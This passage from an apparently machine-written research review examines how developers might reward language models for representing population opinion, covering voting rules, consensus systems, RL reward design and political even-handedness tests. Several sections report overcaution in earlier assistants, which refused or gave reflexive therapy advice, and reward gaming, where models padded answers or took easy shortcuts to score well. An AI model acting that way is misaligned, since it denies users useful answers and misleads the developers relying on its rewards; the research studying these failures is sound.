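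The four voting rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of three questions when the jurors came from all three centuries. On gender equality, plurality and instant runoff usually chose the 16th-century juries' favourite, while Borda and Copeland usually chose the 20th-century juries' favourite.

Freedman suggests that the rule may matter more when juries are more diverse, but the detailed results don't fit this neatly. Jurors within the 20th-century juries ranked the answers almost independently, with an average correlation of 0.08 or 0.09, yet the four rules agreed on all three questions. The 21st-century jurors' rankings were much more alike (0.40 to 0.50), and the rules disagreed on two questions. How much jurors disagree is therefore a poor guide to whether the rule matters. It probably matters more whether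 the candidate answers include a compromise that many people rank second. Three questions and invented voters can illustrate the problem but can't show how often it would arise in a real population.

Freedman favours voting at answer time mainly because values change. A developer can replace the jurors without retraining the language model, whereas a model trained on a representativeness reward would keep the opinions of the population that trained it, unless it also consulted people when answering. Replacing jurors gradually leaves some of them out of date, but Freedman calculates that the effect is small. If a developer recruits a new group every year and keeps the latest five, and values drift by at most δ a year, out-of-date jurors add at most 2δ to the distance between the jury and the current population.

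### Minority views and people left out

One example from Bakker and colleagues illustrates how consensus can disadvantage a minority. They chose it at random from the statements on divisive questions with three opinions. Two participants thought speed limits were mostly fine, and the third wanted lower limits to reduce pollution, fuel use and deaths. The system's statement describes current limits as appropriate and recommends stricter enforcement near schools and educating people about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

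The text includes some of the dissenter's reasons but omits their proposal. It is a reasonable attempt at consensus but a poor report of what the three people think, because a reader could not tell that one of them wanted lower limits. A representativeness reward that counted only average approval could encourage the same kind of omission.

Dissenters fared better in the overall results. The system's statements won more agreement than the baselines, both on average and from the group's least satisfied member. Group members began on different sides of about half the questions. On these questions, 65.6% of the system's statements were less divisive than the original proposal, and in 40.8% of these rounds at least one statement won some agreement from everyone. In the other 59%, no statement satisfied all four or five people, and satisfying a few hundred would be much harder.

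Bakker and colleagues also secretly left some participants' opinions out of the model's input, then asked those participants to rate the resulting statement. The excluded participants agreed with it 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings barely differed, so being left out seems to have affected how well the statement matched their views more than how well written they found it.

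In SAGE, this corresponds to the router leaving someone off the slate. The loss could be larger in SAGE than in Bakker and colleagues' study, where an excluded person might still have benefited if another member held the same view. If the router misses a whole group, nobody on the slate may hold that group's view.

Jarrett and colleagues observe that the Habermas Machine tends to disregard outlier critiques. This makes it robust to eccentric or careless comments, but a minority with only one member in a group of five will often look like an outlier, so its critique may be disregarded too.

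In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) object that the Habermas Machine holds a vote only after a language model has generated complete statements, so the model determines which statements people can vote for. They instead apply a fairness rule while the statement is being written, one token at a time. They represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's opinion, and count a continuation as good for the person if this model assigns it a high probability.

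In the paper's illustration, one person wants solar power and another wants nuclear power. After "We should", the phrase "invest in clean energy" has a probability of 0.7 for both. Adding "with a diverse portfolio" multiplies this by 0.8 for the solar supporter and 0.9 for the nuclear supporter, giving 0.56 and 0.63. "Go nuclear" has a probability of 0.2 for the solar supporter and 0.6 for the nuclear supporter. The rule chooses the statement whose lower score is highest, which is the diverse portfolio, at 0.56 compared with 0.2 for "go nuclear".

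A real statement has far too many possible continuations to check them all. Blair and Larson use beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step. They tested it on three discussions from the Habermas Machine data and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text less surprising. Each score is for the person whose model found the statement most surprising:

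| Method | Worst-case perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Best of four samples from the same model | 6.35 |
| Imitation of the Habermas Machine, with prompted models | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The gap between the first and last rows isn't good evidence that the new statements are fairer. Chinchilla wrote the original statements, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the beam search statements and was also used to calculate the perplexities. A model may well assign higher perplexity to text in another model's style. The comparison with the best of four samples is better, although beam search had more opportunity to optimise the score used in the test.

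The evidence that the score tracks approval is also weak. Blair and Larson compared likelihoods with ratings from 42 people, who each rated five statements about abortion. They described the correlation as somewhat low, although it rose as the model received more of each person's written opinion.

The method could still be useful for a representativeness reward because it scores individual words. When the simulated person was a vegetarian, replacing "chicken" with "tofu" changed the score most at that word. Scores like these might show which sentence lost a group's approval.

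### Models that write people's critiques

Jarrett and colleagues tested whether a model could take a participant's place in the Habermas Machine's process. They fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on critiques by 1,828 people. Each model received a question, a person's opinion and a draft consensus statement, and learned to reproduce the critique the person had written. The test data came from 462 other people.

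Jarrett and colleagues define a good representative as one that leads the group to an outcome worth as much to the participants as the one they would have reached themselves, even if it doesn't copy the person's words. To estimate this, the researchers replaced real critiques with generated ones, let the mediator revise the statement, and used another model to predict how much participants would agree with the revision. Critiques from the fine-tuned models reduced predicted agreement little or not at all, even when they replaced everyone's, while critiques from models without this fine-tuning reduced it significantly.

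This test is easier to pass when the mediator ignores outliers. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one person's critique, a language model judged the final statements about equally close to the originals, whichever model had written the replacement. The differences between models were larger when the researchers replaced everyone's critiques.

One of the examples shows how the test could miss a dropped objection. A participant accepted the idea of a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model kept this worry in its critique, while the smaller one just agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. If the mediator ignores lone objections, both critiques could lead to the same statement.

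It also makes sense to judge a simulated panel by its outcomes when the panel is used for a representativeness reward, because it only has to score drafts as the real people would. But the test would have to include questions on which a minority's votes change the result. It would also need real people. Jarrett and colleagues call them the most solid basis for judging a representative, but didn't use them to validate their own.

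### Reinforcement learning for coverage

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* tests the coverage reward described earlier. The reference perspectives come from ValuePrism, a dataset of social situations. A language model wrote the perspectives, and people reviewed them. A matching procedure pairs each perspective in an answer with at most one reference. Coverage has five times the weight of the term for keeping perspectives distinct.

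Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on the project's own test from 21.0 to 47.2. A separate model scored how strongly the answers implied the reference perspectives. The untrained model scored 27.3 when asked for several perspectives, and GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model, scored 39.2 with the same kind of request.

On an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428 and no longer led GPT-5.4, which scored 0.441. The trained model still did much better than its untrained version did with an explicit request (0.337), so some of what it learned carried over to new questions.

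The most useful result for reward design is that reinforcement learning with an inaccurate reward did worse than a better prompt. On situations with five reference perspectives, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 when trained with the full matching procedure, but only 30.1 when trained with an untuned similarity model and no one-to-one matching. The untrained model scored 33.2 when asked explicitly for several perspectives.

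The experiments also produced a clear case of over-optimisation. Without the term for distinctness, answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, as training pushed the model to match more references by writing more. Coverage was still no higher than with the term (53.9 against 54.6). Giving distinctness as much weight as coverage reduced coverage to 43.7.

Each answer contains a list of perspectives followed by a summary. The coverage reward applies only to the list, but the summaries also improved during training. This is encouraging for SAGE, because a developer may find it easier to score a structured list of views than finished prose.

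### Reinforcement learning for matching shares

Rewards for matching public opinion are easy to get wrong. *ACE-Align* (2026), a project on aligning models with cultural values, describes a simple example, a baseline in which the reward for an answer is the share of survey respondents who chose it.

Suppose people are split 60/30/10 on military service, as before. A model that gave the three answers in those proportions would earn 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 on average. A model that always opposed service would earn 0.6. The reward is computed from the true distribution, but it trains the model to give the majority's answer.

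Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, use a better rule. For questions with unordered options, the reward is

share of people who give the answer − share of the model's recent answers that give it

If 60% of a group opposes service and the model has been opposing it 80% of the time, another answer opposing it receives a reward of −0.2. This favors other answers until the shares match. The calculation uses a separate distribution for each demographic group, such as Republicans or people in a certain age range.

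Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer survey questions as an American fitting a given description would. They compared training on a reward for matching the individual's actual answer with training on that reward combined with this rule. The combined reward reduced the distance from real opinion, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, by 34.5% on familiar questions and 14.6% on new ones, relative to the individual reward alone. Accuracy at predicting individuals was about the same.

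The model was still some way from matching people. Its divergence on familiar questions was 0.068, compared with 0.0075 for a version trained directly on the distributions without reinforcement learning. The accuracy reward may explain part of the difference. Suppose a person's profile reveals nothing beyond their group's 60/30/10 split. With equal weights on accuracy and matching, which Ma and colleagues used, their formula for unordered options balances at 80/20/0, so the least common answer disappears even though the reward includes a term for matching the shares.

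The model trained directly on the distributions matched overall opinion well but lost most of the differences between demographic groups, which it reproduced less accurately than the untrained model did. Its accuracy at predicting individuals' answers to new questions also fell from 51.5% to 45.9%, one of the few losses of ability measured in this literature.

The training algorithm can also undermine a good reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), described earlier, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this comparison changes the goal of training when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in the group.

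They analyse a reward that pays more for popular answers and subtracts a penalty for repeating what other samples say. With two samples, the penalty is the same for both, so it cancels when the algorithm compares them. Only popularity is left, and the model learns to give the most common answer every time. Larger groups reduce the problem without removing it. On the 60/30/10 split, Gao and colleagues' formula gives these results:

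| Samples per question | Oppose service | Support it | Want civilian service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Any number, with the corrected method | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's reward. An answer that adds a missing view gets credit for making the group more representative, even if it isn't better than the other answers.

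Gao and colleagues tested both methods by training a 9-billion-parameter model on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. Before training, the squared error between the model's answer shares and the human ones was 0.20. Ordinary GRPO with two samples raised it to 0.49, and Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. The model's shares were calculated across repeated samples, not within one answer.

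Ordinary GRPO still handles mean ratings and coverage correctly. The proof does apply to win rates within the batch, but Team-GRPO would be the wrong fix. The average win rate in any batch is always one half, so no answer can raise it, and Team-GRPO would remove the voting signal entirely. The fixed set of comparison answers suggested earlier avoids this problem.

### Who voted, and when

The systems differ from a full representativeness reward in different ways.

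| System | Source of the approval or target | When it applies | Check on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | Predicted votes of real group members | Mainly at answer time | Ratings by group members |
| Habermas Machine | Real people's critiques, and a vote on candidates | At answer time | Ratings by participants |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Generated critiques on behalf of real people | At answer time | Language models |
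| Blair and Larson | Models prompted with real people's opinions | At answer time | Language models |
| Freedman | Reward models of invented jurors | At answer time | Simulation only |
| *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* | Reference perspectives | In training | Mainly language models |
| Ma and colleagues | Real survey answers | In training | Real survey answers |
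| Gao and colleagues | Real survey answers | In training | Real survey answers |

None of these systems uses reinforcement learning to train a model on the votes of a simulated panel. The systems that hold votes don't use reinforcement learning, and they vote mainly when generating an answer. The strongest evidence from people comes from the two oldest systems, which aim for agreement rather than an accurate picture of disagreement.

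None of these systems has a reward for harmlessness. Bakker and colleagues dealt with harm mostly by manually removing questions that seemed likely to draw extremist or discriminatory replies, but a general assistant can't choose its questions this way.

Bakker and colleagues' quality ratings partly measure helpfulness. In the coverage experiments, GPT-5.4 rated answers on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The trained Qwen3-8B averaged 4.73, compared with 4.37 for the untrained model with an explicit request for coverage. So by GPT-5.4's ratings, learning to cover more views didn't make the answers worse on these qualities. The answers were about social situations, so the ratings don't show whether the training harmed mathematics, coding or the handling of dangerous requests.

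A second experiment by Gao and colleagues comes closer to combining helpfulness with something like representativeness. On open-ended prompts, they multiplied each answer's quality by a measure of how much it differed from the other samples. Models trained with ordinary GRPO lost diversity in every run, while those trained with Team-GRPO stayed diverse and produced more useful sets of answers. With two samples, ordinary GRPO treats a pair of equally good answers the same whether they are different or identical, so quality alone decides which answer it reinforces. A developer who added a batch-dependent representativeness score to a helpfulness score could lose the representativeness score's effect in the same way, without getting an error from the training code.

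## How can representativeness be combined with helpfulness and harmlessness?

A developer can take a weighted sum of the three scores, set a minimum for one score while maximising another, rank the goals in strict order of priority, or apply the representativeness score only to questions where it is appropriate. A developer can also combine these designs, for example by setting a strict limit on harm and using a weighted sum of the other two scores.

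In the formulas below, H, A and R are an answer's scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and representativeness, each between 0 and 1.

### Adding the scores together

The most common design is the weighted sum:

reward = H + v · A + w · R

Helpfulness has a weight of 1, and v and w set how much the other two scores count relative to it.

Suppose that the four drafts about military service all pass the harmlessness check with the same score, so v makes no difference, and that a judge rates their helpfulness at 0.8 for W (one-sided), 0.9 for X (two-sided), 0.7 for Y (proportional) and 0.3 for Z (empty). If R is the lowest group rating divided by 10, X scores 0.9 + 0.2w and Y scores 0.7 + 0.6w. They tie when w is 0.5, and Y wins at any higher weight. If R is the mean rating divided by 10, X wins at every weight because it has the highest helpfulness and the highest mean.

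The other voting rules give different results again. Copeland scores are divided by 3 here, so that they also run from 0 to 1.

| Voting rule behind R | Winner at low weights | Winner at high weights | Weight at which the winner changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head contests won (Copeland) | X | W | 0.3 |
| Share of first places (plurality) | X | W | 0.33 |
| Lowest group rating | X | Y | 0.5 |
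| Share rating it 5 or above (approval) | X | Y | 2 |
| Nash welfare | X | Y | About 51 |
| Mean rating | X | X | Never |
| Pairwise win rate (Borda) | X | X | Never |

At a weight of 1, W, X or Y could win, depending on the rule. If a developer finds the model's answers unrepresentative, raising the weight may therefore achieve nothing or may push the model towards one-sided answers, so the choice of rule deserves attention first.

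Adding helpfulness also fixes a problem with the lowest group rating, which on its own encouraged the empty answer Z and discouraged X. When w is between 0.5 and 1.5, the sum puts X and Y above the average of the four drafts and W and Z below it. Above 1.5 the update starts to discourage X, and above 2.5 it encourages Z again, so the range of weights that works well here isn't very wide.

### Putting the scores on the same scale

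Weights reflect the relative importance of the scores only if the scores have comparable scales. If the developer forgot to divide the group ratings by 10, a weight of 0.5 would act like a weight of 5.

Putting every score on a scale of 0 to 1 doesn't fully solve this, because training responds to differences between drafts. The standard deviation across the four drafts is 0.23 for helpfulness, 0.21 for the lowest group rating and only 0.07 for the mean rating. At equal weights, the mean rating would have less than a third as much influence as helpfulness.

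*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for GRPO, the group-based training algorithm described earlier. If the scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between one score and the final training signal is that score's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the scores' sum. For two scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first score has little effect on training.

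In their translation experiment, they trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised average readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model answered entirely in English and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time.

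Normalising each score before adding them solves this problem. For each question and each goal, the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each draft's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Two uncorrelated scores then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the training signal, whatever their original units. With this change, the judge preferred the trained Llama model's translations 69% of the time.

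Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each goal separately before combining them, but for a different reason. Suppose GRPO samples two drafts and checks each against two pass-or-fail goals. If one draft fails both goals and the other passes one, the normalised totals are −0.71 and 0.71. The totals are the same if the other draft passes both goals, so GRPO doesn't reward it any more strongly. Normalising each goal first gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. GDPO then applies the weights and rescales the result across the whole batch of questions. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, its accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its compliance with the required format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

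*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes another problem for ordinary GRPO, which arises when goals conflict. When one score tends to rise as another falls, their sum barely varies, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation magnifies noise. At a weight of 0.5 on the lowest group rating, for example, X and Y both total 1.0. If these are the only two drafts and the judge's noise adds 0.001 to one of them, ordinary GRPO clearly favours that draft. GDPO normalises each score before adding them, so noise this small has little effect, but it doesn't preserve the tie either and clearly favours X at the same weight.

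Separate normalisation has costs of its own, and three of them matter for representativeness:

- It ignores the size of a gap when there are only two drafts. With just X and Y, each score becomes a plain win for one and a loss for the other, and Y needs a weight above 1 to overtake X. With all four drafts, the threshold is about 0.45. The same nominal weight can therefore favour different answers depending on what else the model happened to write.
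- It cannot settle an exact trade-off. Liu and colleagues give an example with three drafts, where two pass only one goal and the third passes only the other. They say that GDPO would give non-zero signals here, but at equal weights the two normalised scores cancel exactly.
- It gives trivial differences full weight. If four answers about conscription have harmlessness scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, normalising makes these differences count as much as real differences in helpfulness.

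A pass-or-fail harmlessness score avoids the last problem, since a score that is the same for every draft contributes nothing. A developer could divide the representativeness score by its standard deviation across many questions instead of within one group of drafts. The score would then have little influence on questions where every draft represents people about equally well.

### Setting a minimum for one goal

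Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and they are the goals that developers have the longest record of combining. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate human comparisons for each goal. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Reward models trained on a mixture handled both, and larger ones did better and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture.

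The trained assistants had more trouble. At an earlier stage of the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness while helpfulness still had room to improve. Refusing scores well on harmlessness and is easier to learn than being useful. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which implicitly gave helpfulness more weight.

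They also traced some of the trouble to their data collection. In the harmlessness task, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would be. A representativeness panel could produce the same gap if it only flagged answers that misrepresent people and didn't also rate good ones.

Later researchers turned one goal into a constraint. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2024 and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarises, a reward model scores helpfulness and a separate cost model scores harm. Training looks for the model that achieves

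the highest average helpfulness, subject to average harm ≤ d

where d is a limit that the developer chooses. The algorithm handles the limit by maximising

average of [helpfulness − λ · (harm − d)]

and adjusting λ as it goes. While average harm is above the limit, λ rises and harm costs more. Once harm falls below the limit, λ falls. The developer chooses an acceptable level of harm, and training finds the weight.

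The same design can set a minimum for representativeness. Suppose the developer wants the highest average helpfulness with an average lowest-group score of at least 0.4. Ignoring the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best solution is to write X and Y half the time each, which gives an average helpfulness of 0.8. The weight λ settles at 0.5, the value at which the two answers tied in the weighted sum.

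That solution also shows the design's main weakness, because the average meets the floor even though half of the answers are X, which scores only 0.2. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many methods replace a limit on every answer with this easier limit on the average. A model could also meet an average floor across different questions by representing people very well on zoning rules and very badly on conscription.

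A floor on each answer prevents this but gives the algorithm less to learn from. If any draft with a lowest-group score below 0.5 gets a reward of 0 and the rest get their helpfulness score, drafts W, X, Y and Z receive 0, 0, 0.7 and 0.3. The average is 0.25, so the update encourages Y strongly and Z slightly. W and X get the same reward, so the algorithm can't learn from it that X is the most helpful draft.

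Several methods try to improve on limiting average harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires a high-confidence guarantee on safety, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm. It also presents its own method, which leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model is answering.

Another improvement is to limit refusals as well as harm, which addresses the fault that Bai and colleagues found. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains models that answer questions about images, and its reward depends on the type of prompt:

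- on a harmful prompt, 1 − the probability that the response gives real help with the harmful request
- on a benign prompt, 0.65 · (probability that the response is useful) + 0.35 · (1 − probability that it refuses or deflects)

Two limits, each with its own adjustable λ, cap harmful help and unnecessary refusals. A question about conscription is benign, so a deflecting answer would lose reward through both the main score and the penalty. A developer who adds a representativeness reward would probably want this kind of protection, because several voting rules can reward vague answers.

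Training with constraints is harder than training with weighted rewards. Safe RLHF needs three models (the reward model, the cost model and the assistant), which take a lot of memory and computing power. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained methods as often unstable in practice.

### Ranking the goals in order of priority

Under a strict order of priority, a lower goal only breaks ties. For harmlessness first and helpfulness second:

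answer a beats answer b if A(a) > A(b), or if A(a) = A(b) and H(a) > H(b)

Researchers call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way. It is appealing for safety because a more harmful answer can never win by being more popular or useful. But, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains, the smallest improvement in the first goal outranks any improvement in the second. If two answers scored 0.981 and 0.980 on harmlessness, the first would be chosen even if the second were far more helpful.

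Pass-or-fail scores make ties common, so lower-ranked goals can affect the choice. In the example, all four drafts pass harmlessness, so the choice depends on the next goal. If that goal is helpfulness, X wins and representativeness has no effect, because no two drafts are equally helpful. If it is representativeness, measured by the lowest group rating, Y wins and helpfulness has no effect. Neither order seems right, because both goals matter by degrees. A strict order suits harmlessness much better, because a clear line there is sometimes worth the loss.

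Strict priority is also hard to achieve exactly in a language model. *SPA* (2025) points out that a developer can't perfect harmlessness before starting on helpfulness, so it approximates this priority by building pairs of preferred and rejected answers for training.

A simpler approximation is a conditional reward, where the lower goal earns credit only after the higher goal reaches a threshold t:

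reward = H + w · R if H ≥ t, and H alone otherwise

Liu and colleagues tested this idea on mathematics problems, where the goals were a correct answer and a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Staying short was far easier to learn. Models reached almost a full score for length within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and the model began to relax the length limit noticeably only at a weight of 0.25.

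Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On one set of competition problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Adjusting the weight also had more predictable effects after this change.

The experiment suggests that a developer should find out which goal is easiest to satisfy before tuning any weights. Refusing is an easy way to be harmless, and adding a sentence such as "opinions differ widely" might be an easy way to raise the representativeness reward slightly. Requiring the answer to be helpful too reduces the reward for such shortcuts.

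### Switching the representativeness reward on and off

*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* proposes consulting simulated people for normative questions that have no ground truth. A reward can follow the same boundary:

reward = H + w · c(x) · R

Here c(x) is 1 if x is a contested question of value and 0 otherwise. On a question about the boiling point of water, the model trains on helpfulness alone.

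Someone has to decide what c(x) is. It is better to base this on whether evidence could in principle settle the question than on whether the simulated population disagrees, because people disagree about facts too. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer has a similar problem, since it counts any widely supported answer as reasonable, and some popular views are factually wrong.

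In *Safety as a Budget*, the reward depends on whether the training data labels a prompt harmful or benign. The scorer judges only the response, because models that judge prompts tend to flag benign ones as harmful, and a reward based on their judgments would push the assistant towards refusing everything. A developer could likewise label the training questions as contested or not in advance, with people checking the difficult ones, rather than have a model decide during training.

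When the label is uncertain, c(x) can be the probability that the question is contested. With w = 1 and R set to the lowest group rating, Y beats X if the question is more likely than not to be contested. Using a probability avoids a sudden jump at the boundary, but if a clearly factual question is mistakenly given a probability of 0.3, its answers get a small reward for popularity.

Many questions involve both facts and values. "Would conscription reduce youth unemployment enough to justify it?" depends partly on effects that economists can study and partly on how people weigh freedom against jobs. Using only evidence or only the panel to judge the whole answer would judge one part by the wrong standard. The developer could instead divide the answer into claims, check the factual ones against evidence, and let the panel rate only the ones about values. This would take more work, and people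 might disagree about how to divide the answer.

### Choosing the balance at answer time

Liang and colleagues object to designs that merge scores before an update, because the changes needed for conflicting goals can then interfere with each other, and the model may do worse on all of them. Their alternative, PRISM, trains a separate version of the model for each goal, plus one that learns to produce responses that fail any of the goals. To choose each token, PRISM adds the goal versions' token scores, using adjustable weights, and subtracts the failure version's. The versions share one underlying model with different learned prefixes, so they can run in parallel, although memory and computation still grow with the number of goals.

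PRISM's advantage over the best rival on science questions ranged from 17.8 points for one small model to 0.6 points for another. Liang and colleagues report that PRISM ranked first on tests of helpfulness and safety among the reinforcement learning methods they compared.

PRISM is attractive for a SAGE model because someone could raise the weight on representativeness for a political question and lower it for a recipe, without retraining. But someone still has to choose the weights, because PRISM's ideal combined model optimises a weighted sum of the rewards with an added penalty for failures. If the representativeness version learned from mean ratings, raising its weight would still favour X.

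### When the majority has its facts wrong

Suppose a user asks whether the country spends more on defence than on schools. It doesn't, but 70 of the 100 simulated people believe it does. A correct draft has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a mean rating of 0.4, because it contradicts what many of them believe. A draft that repeats the mistake has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a mean rating of 0.8. In a weighted sum, the mistaken draft wins if w, the weight on the rating, is above 1, so approval from a large enough majority can outweigh accuracy.

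The switch handles this case best. The question is factual, so c(x) is 0 and the panel has no influence. However, questions can be mislabelled, and mixed questions need extra work.

Relying on the helpfulness score as the only safeguard would be unwise. Bai and colleagues describe a test example with two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One is an admission of ignorance, and the other is a polished explanation with mistakes, such as a claim that there are 270 electors in total (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The polished reply scored much higher with their reward models. Current judges are much more capable, but both a panel and a careless judge might still like a fluent answer that repeats a popular misconception, so checking facts against sources is a better protection.

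The model can still mention what people believe when the representativeness reward is switched off. "Most people think defence costs more than schools, but schools cost more" is accurate about both the belief and the budget. A developer can check the reported belief against the simulated population and the budget figures against official accounts, without asking anyone to vote on the answer.

### When a popular view is harmful

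Suppose 55 of the 100 people want to conscript only members of a religious minority. One draft argues for the policy, while another reports that a majority favours it, explains why, and sets out the objections. The majority may well rate the first draft higher.

With a weighted sum, the outcome depends on the size of the gap in harmlessness. Suppose the advocating draft leads by 0.2 in representativeness. If it scores 0.1 for harmlessness and the reporting draft scores 0.9, the advocating draft wins only if the weight on representativeness, w, is more than four times the weight on harmlessness, v. If the harmlessness judge separates the drafts less clearly and gives them 0.6 and 0.7, the advocating draft wins when w is more than half of v. A developer can't know in advance which kind of case will come up.

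The most reliable way to prevent harmful answers is to apply a strict pass-or-fail harmlessness test to every answer before anything else counts. A limit on average harm is weaker. With a limit of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model could still give a maximally harmful answer to one question in 50, and a representativeness reward might concentrate those answers on questions where the majority view is harmful.

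The drawbacks of the strict test depend on what the judge counts as harm. If it fails any answer that mentions the majority's view, the model will leave out what 55 people think, and its description of public opinion will be false. The judge should therefore distinguish reporting a view from arguing for it or helping someone act on it. Even then, the judge will sometimes overrule a majority on a question where reasonable people disagree about what is harmful. Whether that is justified is a moral question that the choice of formula cannot settle.

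### When a user wants a recommendation

An 18-year-old has to choose between the army and civilian service, describes her situation, and asks which to pick. One draft reports that 60% of people her age prefer civilian service and lists their reasons. Another asks about her plans, or makes a recommendation that fits what she has said. The survey draft scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for representativeness, while the recommendation scores 0.9 and 0.3. If the total reward is helpfulness plus w times representativeness, the survey draft scores higher when w is above about 1.7.

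Turning the reward off for personal advice would prevent this, but Kraiczy and colleagues list personal advice, along with contentious political issues, among the areas where deploying SAGE would have the most impact. People who faced the same choice may know things that a general-purpose assistant doesn't.

A conditional reward seems more suitable. If representativeness earns credit only when helpfulness is at least 0.6, the survey loses at every weight. A draft that makes a recommendation and draws on what different people said about their own choices can earn both rewards. The drawback is that the outcome then depends on the helpfulness judge, including its tendency to reward agreement with the user. Anyone who accepts the argument for SAGE may also object to the judge rewarding firm recommendations, because telling someone what they ought to do is the kind of steering that SAGE is supposed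 to avoid. A fair compromise might be to give a recommendation when the user asks "what would you do?" but not when they ask "what do people think?"

### When representing people takes more words

Covering more views takes more space, so a reward for coverage can end up rewarding length, as in the Overton pluralism experiments. Raters may also prefer longer answers for reasons unrelated to whether the answers represent their views.

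A length limit is the simplest constraint to enforce, because counting words requires no judge. But Liu and colleagues' results suggest caution about adding an unconditional reward for brevity. Brevity is so easy to learn that the model may learn it first and do worse on the harder goal, and modest changes to the reward's weight may not help. Rewarding brevity only in answers that already meet a standard of representativeness follows the design that worked in their mathematics experiment, but it would allow more long answers.

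A tight word limit also affects some groups more than others. Cutting Y from 200 words to 100 would leave ten words for the people who want civilian service, which is hardly enough to give a reason. Leaving them out may be the easiest way to save words if the reward is the mean rating, but it would be penalised heavily if the reward is the lowest group rating. Stating the shares in figures, as suggested earlier, would leave room for one good sentence on each view.

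### What developers do about political even-handedness

Large developers already train and test for something related to representativeness, though they define it differently. *Measuring political bias in Claude*, a November 2025 post by Anthropic, describes using reinforcement learning to reward responses that fit a written list of character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This is probably the closest method that developers have described publicly to using a political reward alongside the usual ones.

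Anthropic's test of political even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite political sides, such as asking for an argument in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A language model judges whether the two responses are equally thorough and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in 46% of cases, so a model can treat both sides alike and still give each user a one-sided answer.

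OpenAI's test, published in October 2025 as *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from neutral to politically charged. A language model grades the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, escalating the user's political language, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. Both companies may have changed their methods since late 2025.

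Neither test measures what any population thinks. X gives equal space to the cases for and against military service, so it would do well on both tests, and equally well in a country where 95% of people opposed military service. Y might score lower because it covers opposition more than support. Neither test would probably detect that X leaves out civilian service, because a pair of opposite prompts doesn't include a third position.

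Even-handedness still has practical advantages. Testing for it doesn't require a simulated population, so it avoids the errors such a population would introduce, and it directly shows whether a model treats people differently because of their politics. A representativeness reward doesn't test this unless the training questions include users who reveal their views. A developer could use both by requiring the model to argue each side's case equally well, whoever is asking, and separately checking that it reports how many people are on each side. An answer could then argue equally well for and against conscription while still saying that opponents outnumber supporters two to one.

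## Can simulated voters be trusted to give the reward?

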